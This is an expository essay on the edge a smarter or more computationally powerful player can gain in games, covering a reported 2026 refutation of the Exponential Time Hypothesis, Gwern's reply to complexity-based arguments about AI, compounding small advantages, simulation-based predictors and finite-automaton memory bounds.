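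AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster method, and both companies published machine-checked proofs. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

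$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors, it is still about 0.66 when $n = 2^{100}$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed only about $2^{400}$ operations.

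A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such puzzles. He also notes that P versus NP remains open. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would show that P and NP are the same, but the new algorithms are far slower than that.

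The results on chess, checkers, Go, Hex, Othello and Rabin's game don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so they hold even if it is false. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) assumed ETH in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which studies the search for a good equilibrium in games that have several. For example, suppose two friends who can't talk to each other each choose between two cafés. They get 5 each if they meet at the better one, 1 each if they meet at the worse one, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but meeting at the better one gives a much higher total payoff.

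Braverman and colleagues showed how to turn a 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ variables into a two-player game. If the puzzle has a solution, the game has an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1 per player. If not, every approximate equilibrium has an average payoff below some fixed number smaller than 1. Finding a nearly best approximate equilibrium therefore solves the puzzle. The game is large, with a table of size $N \approx 2^{\sqrt{n}}$. A method that takes $N^{\log N}$ steps on the game takes about

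$$\left(2^{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{\sqrt{n}} = 2^n$$

steps on the puzzle, no better than trying every assignment. Anything much faster on the game would have contradicted ETH, so they concluded that the quasi-polynomial method was about the best possible.

Their translation is still correct, but the conclusion relied on a hypothesis that has since failed. Fortnow points out that a result can still be true after the hypothesis behind it fails. The new algorithms also don't give a faster way to solve the games, because the translation only turns puzzles into games. A polynomial-time method for finding the best equilibrium would solve 3-SAT in roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. With 10,000 variables and constant factors ignored, that is $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$, a far greater saving than the new algorithms achieve.

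Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, proposed replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. They proved it equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent is smaller than $n$ by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$. For the games of Braverman and colleagues, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out any method that takes $N^{(\log N)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, which is almost the original bound. Finding the exact best equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT up to a polynomial-time translation, and the proof of that doesn't depend on ETH.

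*Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) used ETH to prove similar bounds for related tasks, such as finding an approximate equilibrium that gives one player the highest payoff. Rubinstein lists another example, the problem of deciding what an informed outsider should reveal to the players of a zero-sum game. All these proofs use games of size about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, so the bounds should still follow from the older hypothesis in much the same way. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026), published on 10 September, gave a new bound based on ETH for free games, in which two cooperating players answer independently chosen questions without communicating.

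Finding any approximate equilibrium, good or bad, is a separate problem. Rubinstein proved that the quasi-polynomial method is essentially the best possible for this problem, assuming that End of a Line takes exponential time. Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms don't directly contradict this assumption, because its usual form already allows savings of that size. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) makes this clear in its version of the theorem, which states that a much faster way to find approximate equilibria would solve End of a Line in $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had already noted in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that a weaker quasi-polynomial bound would survive even larger savings, because it requires only that a related problem about circuits take about $2^{n^{\alpha}}$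 steps for some $\alpha$ above one half.

### Does hardness keep the smarter player's edge small?

Some writers have argued much more broadly from complexity theory that extra intelligence gains very little because it soon runs into hard problems. The technologist Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both made versions of this argument about AI. The writer Gwern quotes and answers them in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

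Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of claims. Most tasks that need intelligence are in hard complexity classes, and no one can solve large instances of such problems. The best player can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. This brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The argument is valid, but it fails if any one of these claims is false.

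Many important tasks are in hard complexity classes, but those classes describe the difficulty of finding exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but researchers have found the exact shortest route for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest. As another example, Gwern cites a planning program that solved a logic puzzle with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds.

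Hard problems are more difficult to avoid in a game than on a map, because the opponent helps choose the positions. Gwern mentions quicksort, a sorting method that is usually very fast but that an attacker can slow down by supplying the worst possible list. Encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard even on typical inputs. When the weaker player can set the problem, its hardness may well protect that player.

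The claim that the best player can solve only slightly larger problems is partly true when players differ only in speed. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries every line needs about 35 times as much work to search one move further. A computer 1,000 times as fast would search only about two moves further. A better method can help much more. Alpha-beta search, which skips lines that one side would never allow, can search up to twice as far with the same work. Gwern adds that a powerful player may also be able to get more hardware, so the comparison shouldn't assume a fixed amount of computing power.

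Seeing just two moves further ahead can decide a game. If one player looks six moves ahead and the other eight, only the second will notice a trap that closes on the seventh. Rewards in a contest often go to whoever does better, regardless of the margin. Gwern's example is a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second.

Naam also offers a calculation that assumes the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new one only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 percent of the AI's own level. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. The calculation is also about how fast a gap in intelligence could grow, and a player who is already ahead may benefit from the existing gap even if it never grows.

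Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them will never need to worry about running out of work. He also gave chess and Go as examples of games that computers play at a superhuman level. Gwern points out that these games are hard in the same sense that Myhrvold expected to protect mathematicians. The refutation of ETH is now an example from mathematics.

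The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that if P and NP are different, that limits human brains as well as computers. Robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every NP problem quickly. They would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better rules of thumb, even if those rules were far from perfect.

When perfect play is too hard to compute, neither player can play perfectly, so one can be better than the other. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy, so a genius has no edge over a careful child. If perfect chess were equally easy, every game between careful players would have the same result, and the world's best player would have no edge.

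When perfect play is hard to compute, a smarter player can have an edge but isn't guaranteed one. Suppose the rules of chess allowed Black to declare a draw before making their first move. Solving an arbitrary position on a large board would be just as hard, but no White player, however smart, could beat a Black player who used this rule. Gwern's reply refutes the claim that hardness must keep an edge small, but it doesn't show that the smarter player has an edge in every game.

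### How small edges add up

A small advantage can matter a lot over many rounds, contrary to the argument's last step, which was that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. Suppose the smarter player has a 51 percent chance of winning each round, there are no draws, and the rounds are independent. The advantage is barely noticeable in one round, but the player has about a 73 percent chance of winning more than half of 1,000 rounds and about a 98 percent chance of winning more than half of 10,000.

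| Chance of winning each round | Ahead after 100 rounds | Ahead after 1,000 rounds | Ahead after 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50.1% | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| 51% | 54% | 73% | 98% |
| 55% | 82% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

The first figure is below 50 percent because 100 rounds end in a tie about 8 percent of the time.

The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. For a player who wins 51 percent of rounds, the expected lead after 1,000 rounds is 20 wins, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing from luck) of about 32. After 10,000 rounds, the expected lead is 200 and the standard deviation is only 100. A player with half the edge needs four times as many rounds to be equally sure of finishing ahead.

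Stakes that carry over from round to round have a similar effect. Suppose two players start with the same number of chips, $N$, and bet one chip a round until one of them has none left. The player who wins 51 percent of the rounds ends up with all the chips with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.49/0.51)^N}$$

This is about 60 percent with 10 chips each and 98 percent with 100.

Small differences in blunder rate can also add up within a single game. Suppose each player makes 40 moves, and one blunders on 1 percent of moves and the other on 2 percent. The more careful player has a 67 percent chance of finishing without a blunder, and the other has a 45 percent chance. In about 37 games out of 100, only the less careful player blunders, and in about 15, only the more careful one does. If a lone blunder always loses, the more careful player wins about five of these games for every two losses.

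Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, whose rating peaked at 2882. The usual rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 points a game. Gwern treats this as a 94 percent chance of winning each game, which makes the chance of winning a five-game match about 99.8 percent. The true figures would differ somewhat, because an expected score counts each draw as half a point.

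These calculations assume a constant edge and independent rounds. If the edge comes from a theory about one opponent and the theory is wrong, the losses will cluster instead of cancelling out. Some contests happen only once, so a 51 percent chance of winning can't build up over many rounds. Repetition also can't create an edge where there is none, as in matching pennies against an opponent who chooses by flipping a fair coin.

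## Predicting an opponent by simulating it

Unlike a fair coin, a program that chooses heads or tails by a fixed rule is predictable, because it always makes the same choice when given the same input. Anyone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer can run it before each round, see the next move and win. A player without a copy can run every program the opponent might be using and see which ones fit the play so far. Both methods depend on computation, so the player with more of it counts as the smarter one in this kind of contest.

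### A predictor that runs every possible opponent

Hibbard studied repeated matching pennies between two programs, a predictor that wins a round by matching and an evader that wins by differing. Before each round, each program receives the other's past moves and computes its own next move. Neither can use random numbers. The predictor "learns to predict" the evader if it wins every round from some point on, no matter how many it loses before then.

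The evader has a time limit, a function $f$ that grows with the number of rounds. After some early rounds, it must produce its $n$-th move within $f(n)$ steps. Hibbard proved that for every increasing function $f$ that a program can compute, a single predictor learns to predict every evader that keeps to the limit. After $n$ rounds, this predictor chooses its next move as follows:

1. It runs every program up to $n$ bits long as if that program were the evader, with the predictor's own past moves as input, and stops each one after $f(n+1)$ steps.
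2. It discards any program that didn't finish in time or whose first $n$ moves differ from the evader's real moves.
3. It puts the surviving programs in a fixed order, shortest first, and copies the next move of the first one. If none survive, it makes a default move.

A small example shows the method at work. Suppose the predictor has to consider only four rules, in this order:

- A: always show heads.
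- B: alternate, starting with heads.
- C: start with heads, then repeat the predictor's last move.
- D: start with heads, then show the opposite of the predictor's last move.

The evader is using rule D.

| Round | Rule the predictor copies | Predictor | Evader | Rules that still fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Heads | Heads | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A | Heads | Tails | B, D |
| 3 | B | Heads | Tails | D |
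| 4 | D | Tails | Tails | D |
| 5 | D | Heads | Heads | D |

The predictor loses two rounds and then wins every round, although the evader reacts to its moves.

The full proof works the same way. Suppose the evader's program is 50 bits long. Once 50 rounds have passed and the evader consistently stays within the time limit, its program is always among the survivors, because its simulated moves match the real ones. From then on, the predictor can lose a round only by copying a program that comes earlier in the order. Each such loss rules out the program it copied, so the predictor never copies that program again. Fewer than $2^{51}$ programs come earlier, so the predictor must eventually stop losing.

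An evader can use the same method. It runs every possible predictor, finds the first one that fits the play so far, and plays the opposite of that predictor's next move. Either player can therefore win with enough extra computation, and Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources.

The predictor is impractical. After 100 rounds, it has to run about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs to choose a single move. The proof also doesn't cover a match between a predictor and an evader built for the same $f$, because each needs more than $f(n)$ steps and is only built to handle opponents that stay within that limit.

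The number of lost rounds is easier to reduce. Suppose the predictor knows that the evader's program has at most 50 bits and always stays within the limit. It can follow the majority of the surviving programs instead of the first one. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the survivors drop out, so the predictor loses at most 50 rounds. It still has to run all the programs, but it no longer needs an astronomically long match.

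### Players with small memories

Hibbard also ran software experiments with much simpler players. Each player used a lookup table to learn its opponent's behaviour, and the table's size represented the player's computing resources. The tables normally started at the same size, then grew or shrank as the players won or lost rounds. He added occasional random moves so the runs wouldn't all end the same way. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the resources and kept them. When he made the random moves more frequent, neither player could keep all the resources.

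The larger tables probably did help, but he gives no win rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Luck can also concentrate resources, but if luck were the whole explanation, more random moves should not have made the game stable.

A larger machine doesn't always win. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Both machines sorted the state of play into eight types, according to who had won the last two rounds and whether a player had switched sides between them. For each type, Hagelbarger's machine kept a running count, from −3 to +3, of whether repeating or switching would have won. Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and stored only what the opponent had done the last two times that type came up. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted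 it again; otherwise it played at random.

Colleagues of Hagelbarger and Shannon connected the two men's matching pennies machines for several thousand games, and Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, recreated both in software and got a similar result. Shannon's machine won all ten matches of 200 rounds, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2, probably partly because it could adapt after two rounds of a given type, while a count of +3 in Hagelbarger's machine takes longer to reverse.

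Breazu and colleagues then wrote a program with a much longer memory. It searches the whole match for earlier stretches that resemble the latest rounds and checks what the opponent did next. This program also won all its 200-round matches, with average scores of 112.6 to 87.4 against Hagelbarger's machine and 113.7 to 86.3 against Shannon's. After 50 rounds it was still behind in a few matches, because it had little history to search.

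### Every predictor has a sequence it can't predict

Hibbard adapted his proof from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), in which Legg proved that no program can learn to predict every sequence of bits that a program can generate. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. This is a diagonal argument, like the one about the contrary program that defeats any fast method of predicting other programs.

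Random guessing doesn't solve the problem. If the predictor gives only a probability for each bit, the contrary program can estimate these probabilities and output the less likely bit, so the predictor is right at most about half the time.

The argument also shows how complex a powerful predictor has to be. Let $K(p)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictor $p$, the length of its shortest program. The contrary program needs only a copy of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so its length is at most $K(p) + c$, where $c$ is a small constant. If $p$ can learn every sequence that has a program of up to $n$ bits, the contrary program must be longer than $n$ bits. Therefore

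$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate must be about a million bits long. Legg shows that a predictor only slightly longer is enough.

A simple predictor can still beat some very complex opponents. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right every time on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if the sequence begins with a million patternless bits.

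Hibbard's predictor is only an apparent exception to the rule. It is short but can handle evaders of any length because those evaders have a time limit. The contrary program that would beat it has to run the predictor itself, which takes more than the $f(n)$ steps allowed. A powerful predictor therefore has to be either long or slow.

The strongest predictors also can't be identified by mathematical proof. Any consistent set of axioms has a complexity limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits. For any level of complexity above that limit, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular program learns all sequences up to that level. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, then output the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor that powerful can't have one.

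A short program can be enough to beat one given opponent. *Game Derandomization* (Epstein, 2024) considers a game of $N$ rounds in which a player gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. In a long match, a player who chooses each move by tossing a fair coin has a better than one in 6.4 chance of finishing at least $\sqrt{N}$ points ahead, which is 100 points in a match of 10,000 rounds. Epstein uses this to prove that, against any given opponent except certain exotic ones, some short program without random moves can reach that score with almost the same probability. If the opponent doesn't use random moves either, nothing depends on chance, so the program is certain to reach it. The proof doesn't include a practical way to find the program before the match.

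### When both players can read each other's code

A player who has the opponent's code doesn't need to search through every possible program. But the opponent might have that player's code too. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) studies contests between two learning algorithms that receive each other's source code. Each algorithm has unlimited time to compute before it outputs a playing program. The playing programs have strict time limits, so there are finitely many of them, and the algorithms can work out which beats which.

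In some games, a learning algorithm can ignore its rival's code. If both players choose a number on a die and the higher number wins, the best choice is always six. Klimenko and Klimenko call a game strongly intransitive if every choice by either player loses to some choice by the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. They prove that no learning algorithm beats every rival in such a game.

Suppose that some algorithm, the champion, did beat every rival. It would have to finish its computation against each of them, since it can't win without a playing program. A rival could then do the following:

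1. Run the champion's code, with the rival's own code as the input.
2. Wait for the champion's playing program.
3. Output a playing program that beats it.

In the real contest, the champion receives the same input and produces the same playing program, so it loses. The rival needs its own code for the first step, which it can get using a standard technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

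The champion might try to simulate the rival in the same way. Each would then run a copy of the other, which would run a copy of the first, and so on. Neither would ever finish, so the champion wouldn't beat this rival. The theorem rules out a program that always wins, but choosing at random is still a safe strategy.

Klimenko and Klimenko use their theorem to give a new proof of a result by Turing. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, a learning algorithm could use it to check whether its rival would finish. If the rival never finished, the algorithm could output any playing program and prove that the rival would never produce one, which counts as a win. If the rival did finish, the algorithm could run it, look at its playing program and output a counter.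 The algorithm would then beat every rival, which is impossible in a strongly intransitive game.

Their third theorem covers all games, including those where one choice beats everything the opponent can play. Because no program solves the halting problem, some computations run forever although the supposed champion can't prove it. A rival that starts one of these never submits a playing program, and the champion can't claim the win. Klimenko and Klimenko suggest that a weaker side expecting to lose could stall this way while hiding its intentions.

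Stalling works here only because the learning stage has no deadline and an unfinished contest counts as undecided. It would fail in a tournament that counted a late entry as a loss. The theorem for strongly intransitive games doesn't depend on stalling, although the rival would need enough time to run the champion's code.

### When a program may never answer

A program that runs forever can also give one side an edge in matching pennies. The philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar game to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson's reply relied on the halting problem without naming it. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) analyses two formal versions of repeated matching pennies between programs.

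In the first version, the players can use only programs that always finish. A player may choose a program at random before the match, but can't make random choices during it. Brand and Dowe prove that this game has no equilibrium. Suppose the evader chooses from an infinite list of programs, with a fixed probability for each. Some finite part of the list, perhaps the first thousand programs, must account for 99 percent of the probability. A matcher who knows this can store those programs, play the moves of the first, and switch to the next after each loss. With 99 percent probability, the matcher will lose fewer than a thousand rounds and win all the others, however long the match lasts.

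An evader who knows the matcher's probabilities can do the same in reverse. So whichever player adapts to the other wins nearly everything, and no pair of strategies is stable. Von Neumann's minimax theorem doesn't apply, because there are infinitely many programs.

The second version also allows programs that may run forever, and a program that never answers counts as showing tails. The matcher now has a single strategy that loses only a finite number of rounds against every possible evader. It goes through a list of all programs, copying the current program's move each round and switching to the next program after each loss. If the current program runs forever, the matcher does too, so its move counts as tails. The evader's own program is on the list, so the matcher eventually stops losing.

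The evader can't use the same trick. It would have to show heads whenever the program it was running never answered, but however long it waited, the answer might still come. The matcher therefore has an enormous edge over an evader with equally unlimited computation, entirely because of its role in the game. Nobody could hold a real match under these rules, because a referee would have to score moves that never arrive.

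### When prediction is not enough

In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) point out that rock-paper-scissors is easy to play against a known program. The player computes the opponent's next move and chooses the move that beats it. This works because a correct prediction is worth the same whichever move the opponent makes, so the player can ignore how the opponent will react later.

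In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a move that scores well now may lead to worse treatment later. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in this and many other repeated games, when later rounds count for less than earlier ones, a program can follow a strategy to which no program can play a best response. The main idea is easier to see when the payoff is the average over an endless match.

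The payoffs are the same as before, 4 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. An opponent uses rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on to quiz the player. The nth question is whether program number n, given n as input, outputs 0 or something else. The player cooperates to answer "0" and defects to answer "something else".

The opponent cooperates at first and gradually runs all these programs in the background. If a program finishes and shows that the player's answer was wrong, the opponent defects forever. It does the same if the player defects in a round that isn't part of the quiz.

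A player who got every answer right would average 4, because the quiz rounds are too rare to affect the average. Either answer is safe for programs that never finish, so a complete set of safe answers exists. But no program can produce them all. If a player's program did, someone could write a second program that computes the player's answer about that second program and then outputs whatever makes the answer wrong. Every player who follows a program therefore either breaks the rule about defecting or eventually gives a wrong answer. After that, the player earns at most 1 a round, so the long-run average is at most 1.

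An opponent of this kind doesn't need much computing power. Dargaj and Simonsen report that Fortnow and Whang found a polynomial-time strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma against which no program can play even nearly optimally.

Dargaj and Simonsen showed that, when the payoff is a long-run average, a game has such strategies exactly when some correctly predicted moves are worth more to the player than others. This rules out ordinary matching pennies, where a correct prediction always earns 1. In the uneven version, correctly predicting heads earns the matcher 2 and correctly predicting tails earns 1, so an opponent could reward right answers by showing heads more often. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent would pay for these rewards. A matcher who simply predicted each move would still earn at least 1 a round, far above the game's value of 1/5. The smarter player can therefore have a large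 edge even when no program can find the most profitable response.

### Are some players better on average over all games?

Every predictor fails completely against some sequence, so a fair comparison might use each predictor's average score over all sequences. If every sequence counts equally, that average is the same for all predictors. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses, and any method of prediction gets an average of 1.5 tosses right, because each new toss is heads in half of the sequences that match the tosses so far and tails in the other half.

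David Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar tie between methods of searching for the best option in their "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, all methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well. Their paper *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* shows that some methods can do better than others when a player practises before facing an opponent.

In the smallest example, the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination pays the player either 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. During practice games, the player has tried both moves against the second reply, and received 1/2 for the first move and 1 for the second. The real opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

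Four payoff tables fit these results. In all four, the first move guarantees only 1/2. The second guarantees 1 in two of them and 1/2 in the other two, for an average of 3/4, so a player who chooses the second move does better on average than one who chooses the first. More generally, a player who uses the practice results sensibly does better than one who uses them badly, even when every possible game counts equally.

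The choice of practice games matters too. Suppose there are ten possible replies to every move, the payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the player has ten practice games. The formulas of Wolpert and Macready give these average scores against the worst reply:

| Practice | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.091 |
| One reply to each of ten moves | 0.100 |
| All ten replies to one move | 0.123 |

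In the last case, the player uses the tested move if its worst result was good enough and otherwise picks a different one. Testing one move thoroughly helps more because a single untested reply can ruin a move that looked good.

The better player keeps this advantage against a less capable opponent. If the opponent in the smallest example knows only a quarter of the payoffs, the average scores rise to 5/8 for the first move and 7/8 for the second, so the difference is still 1/4.

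These advantages depend on having a final match against an opponent. Wolpert and Macready find that the tie returns in typical models of biological evolution, where species adapt to one another and there is no champion. Service and Tauritz, in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, later found another case in which the tie does not hold. An average over all payoff tables gives most of its weight to games with no pattern, so it may be a poor guide to the games people play.

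### There is no strongest program

Among programs that always answer and never use random numbers, matching pennies has no strongest player. The predictor that beats every evader within the time limit $f$ needs more than $f(n)$ steps for its own moves, but it stays within some larger limit $g$. The evader built for $g$ therefore beats this predictor in all but a finite number of rounds. A predictor built for an even larger limit beats that evader, and so on without end.

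Enough extra computation can therefore beat any given deterministic opponent at matching pennies, but no single program can beat them all. The smarter player also needs a match long enough to make up for the rounds lost while learning, and a game in which predicting the opponent's moves helps. Hibbard's method uses far more computation than most opponents require, since an opponent with a small memory soon starts to repeat itself. Simulation doesn't help against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, but an opponent who imitates a coin with a program is still deterministic and can be beaten with enough computation.

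## How much larger the smarter player must be

Hibbard's predictor needs vastly more computation than its opponent, but a much smaller advantage might be enough. Game theorists have studied this question for players with a fixed amount of memory, where "smarter" means having more memory. They found that in long matches of matching pennies, a player needs exponentially more memory than the opponent to predict nearly every move, at least if we measure memory in states.

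### Players as finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has a move to play and a rule for choosing the next state based on the opponent's move. An automaton's size is its number of states. The automaton below has two states and plays matching pennies as the mismatcher, who wins when the coins differ.

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent shows heads | Next state if the opponent shows tails |
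| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (start) | Heads | B | A |
| B | Tails | B | A |

Here are five rounds against an opponent who shows heads, heads, tails, tails, heads:

| Round | State | Automaton | Opponent | Automaton's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Heads | Heads | Loses |
| 2 | B | Tails | Heads | Wins |
| 3 | B | Tails | Tails | Loses |
| 4 | A | Heads | Tails | Wins |
| 5 | A | Heads | Heads | Loses |

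After the first round, this automaton always shows the opposite of the other player's last move. A player who shows heads every time loses every round but the first, while one who alternates heads and tails, starting with heads, wins every round. An automaton needs only two states to alternate. In general, beating a known automaton takes no more states than that automaton has. The difficulty is that the player doesn't know which automaton the opponent has chosen.

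In the standard model, the smaller player chooses an automaton with $k$ states and the larger player chooses one with $m$ states. Each may choose at random. The two automata then play forever, and the score is the average payoff per round. This average always exists because there are only $k \times m$ combinations of states, so the play eventually repeats.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) limits the complexity of the players' strategies but not the difficulty of choosing them. Players can think for as long as they like before the match, but the automata that play for them have a limited size and can't toss coins during play. Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, notes that the zero-sum theory would be trivial if they could, since a one-state automaton that tosses a fair coin guarantees the value of matching pennies. Players can randomize only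 when they choose an automaton, and the question is how long this can protect the player with the smaller one.

### Why a polynomial advantage earns nothing in the limit

Ben-Porath proved that the larger player gains nothing in the limit unless $m$ grows exponentially with $k$. More exactly, suppose that $m$ is at least $k$ and that

$$\frac{\log m}{k} \to 0 \quad\text{as } k \to \infty$$

The value of the long match then tends to the value of the one-shot game, which is 0 in matching pennies. The condition holds if $m$ is $k^2$, $k^{100}$ or even $2^{\sqrt{k}}$. It fails if $m$ is $2^{k/10}$, because the ratio then stays fixed.

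The smaller player can defend itself by tossing a fair coin $k$ times before the match and building an automaton that shows the results in order, over and over. The automaton needs one state for each toss and ignores everything the opponent does.

After one pass through the list, the larger player has seen all $k$ results. But because it is an automaton, its only memory of them is which of its $m$ states it is in. Its predictions during the next pass depend only on that state and the tosses seen since. Each state is therefore like a fixed method for predicting $k$ fresh coin tosses, and the larger player does well only if one of these $m$ methods happens to predict them well.

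When $k$ is 10,000, the chance that a given method predicts at least 55 percent of the tosses is less than one in $10^{21}$. A player with a million states has a million such methods, but the chance that any of them does this well is below one in $10^{15}$. As $k$ grows, each method's chance falls exponentially, so the number of states must grow exponentially to offset it.

The theorem is about a limit, and small automata can be a long way from it. The same kind of counting gives a ceiling $q$ on the share of moves that the larger player can predict, on average, against a random cycle of $k$ tosses:

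$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) = \frac{\log_2 m}{k}$$

The table shows the ceiling when the larger player has $k^3$ states.

| Smaller player's states | Larger player's states | Most the larger player can predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 million | 76% |
| 1,000 | $10^9$ | 60% |
| 10,000 | $10^{12}$ | 54% |
| 100,000 | $10^{15}$ | 51% |

The ceiling falls towards 50 percent, but slowly. With 100 states against a million, the random cycle guarantees only that the smaller player loses at most about 0.51 a round, which would still be a very large edge for the opponent. A million-state automaton may not be able to win that much. The automata in Peretz's *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata* (2013) approach the ceiling as $k$ grows, but at $k = 100$ their first stage alone would need more than a million states.

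### The threshold near $2^k$

An exponential advantage in states does help. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that in matching pennies, a player needs about $2^k$ states to predict almost every move of an opponent with $k$ states. Neyman had already shown that if the larger player has $2.001^k$ states, the smaller player's average score tends to −1, the worst possible. Neyman and Spencer showed that this average doesn't change suddenly at $2^k$. If the larger player has $1.999^k$ states, the smaller player's average stays slightly above −1 but very close to it.

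In other games, the base of the exponential is the number of moves available to the player with fewer moves, which is 3 in rock-paper-scissors. Above the threshold, the larger player scores as well as someone who sees each of the opponent's moves in advance.

For $k = 100$, $2^k$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, more than $10^{24}$ times the million states in the table. At this $k$, $2.001^k$ is only about 10 percent larger than $1.999^k$, but at $k = 10{,}000$ it is about 22,000 times as large.

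Neyman's survey gives the simplest way to build the larger automaton:

1. Write down $k$ random guesses at the opponent's next $k$ moves. They form a block of $k$ states, one for each guess.
2. Choose a random return point within the block.
3. Make many blocks like this and put them in order.
4. During the match, play the guesses in the current block one by one. After a wrong guess, go to the start of the next block.
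5. After $k$ correct guesses in a row, jump back to the return point and carry on from there.

While the opponent keeps losing, each of its states leads to one fixed next state. It has only $k$ states, so after $k$ losses in a row it must be back in a state it has already been in. If the larger player then repeats its guesses starting from that earlier point, they will be right again, and it will win every round from then on.

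For example, the block "heads, tails" beats the two-state automaton above. The automaton shows heads, loses and moves to B, then shows tails, loses and returns to A, so the block's return point should be its first guess. A random block has a one in four chance of containing the right guesses and a one in two chance of having the right return point, so it succeeds one time in eight.

Against an opponent with $k$ states, a block succeeds with probability at least $1/(k\,2^k)$. If the larger player has $5k\,2^k$ blocks, the chance that they all fail is below 1 percent. These blocks use $5k^2\,2^k$ states in total, which is 512,000 against a ten-state opponent. Against a 100-state opponent, the total is about $6 \times 10^{34}$, or 50,000 times $2^{100}$. Theorists can ignore the factor of $5k^2$ because $2.001^k$ eventually outgrows $5k^2\,2^k$, but this happens only once $k$ passes about 46,000.

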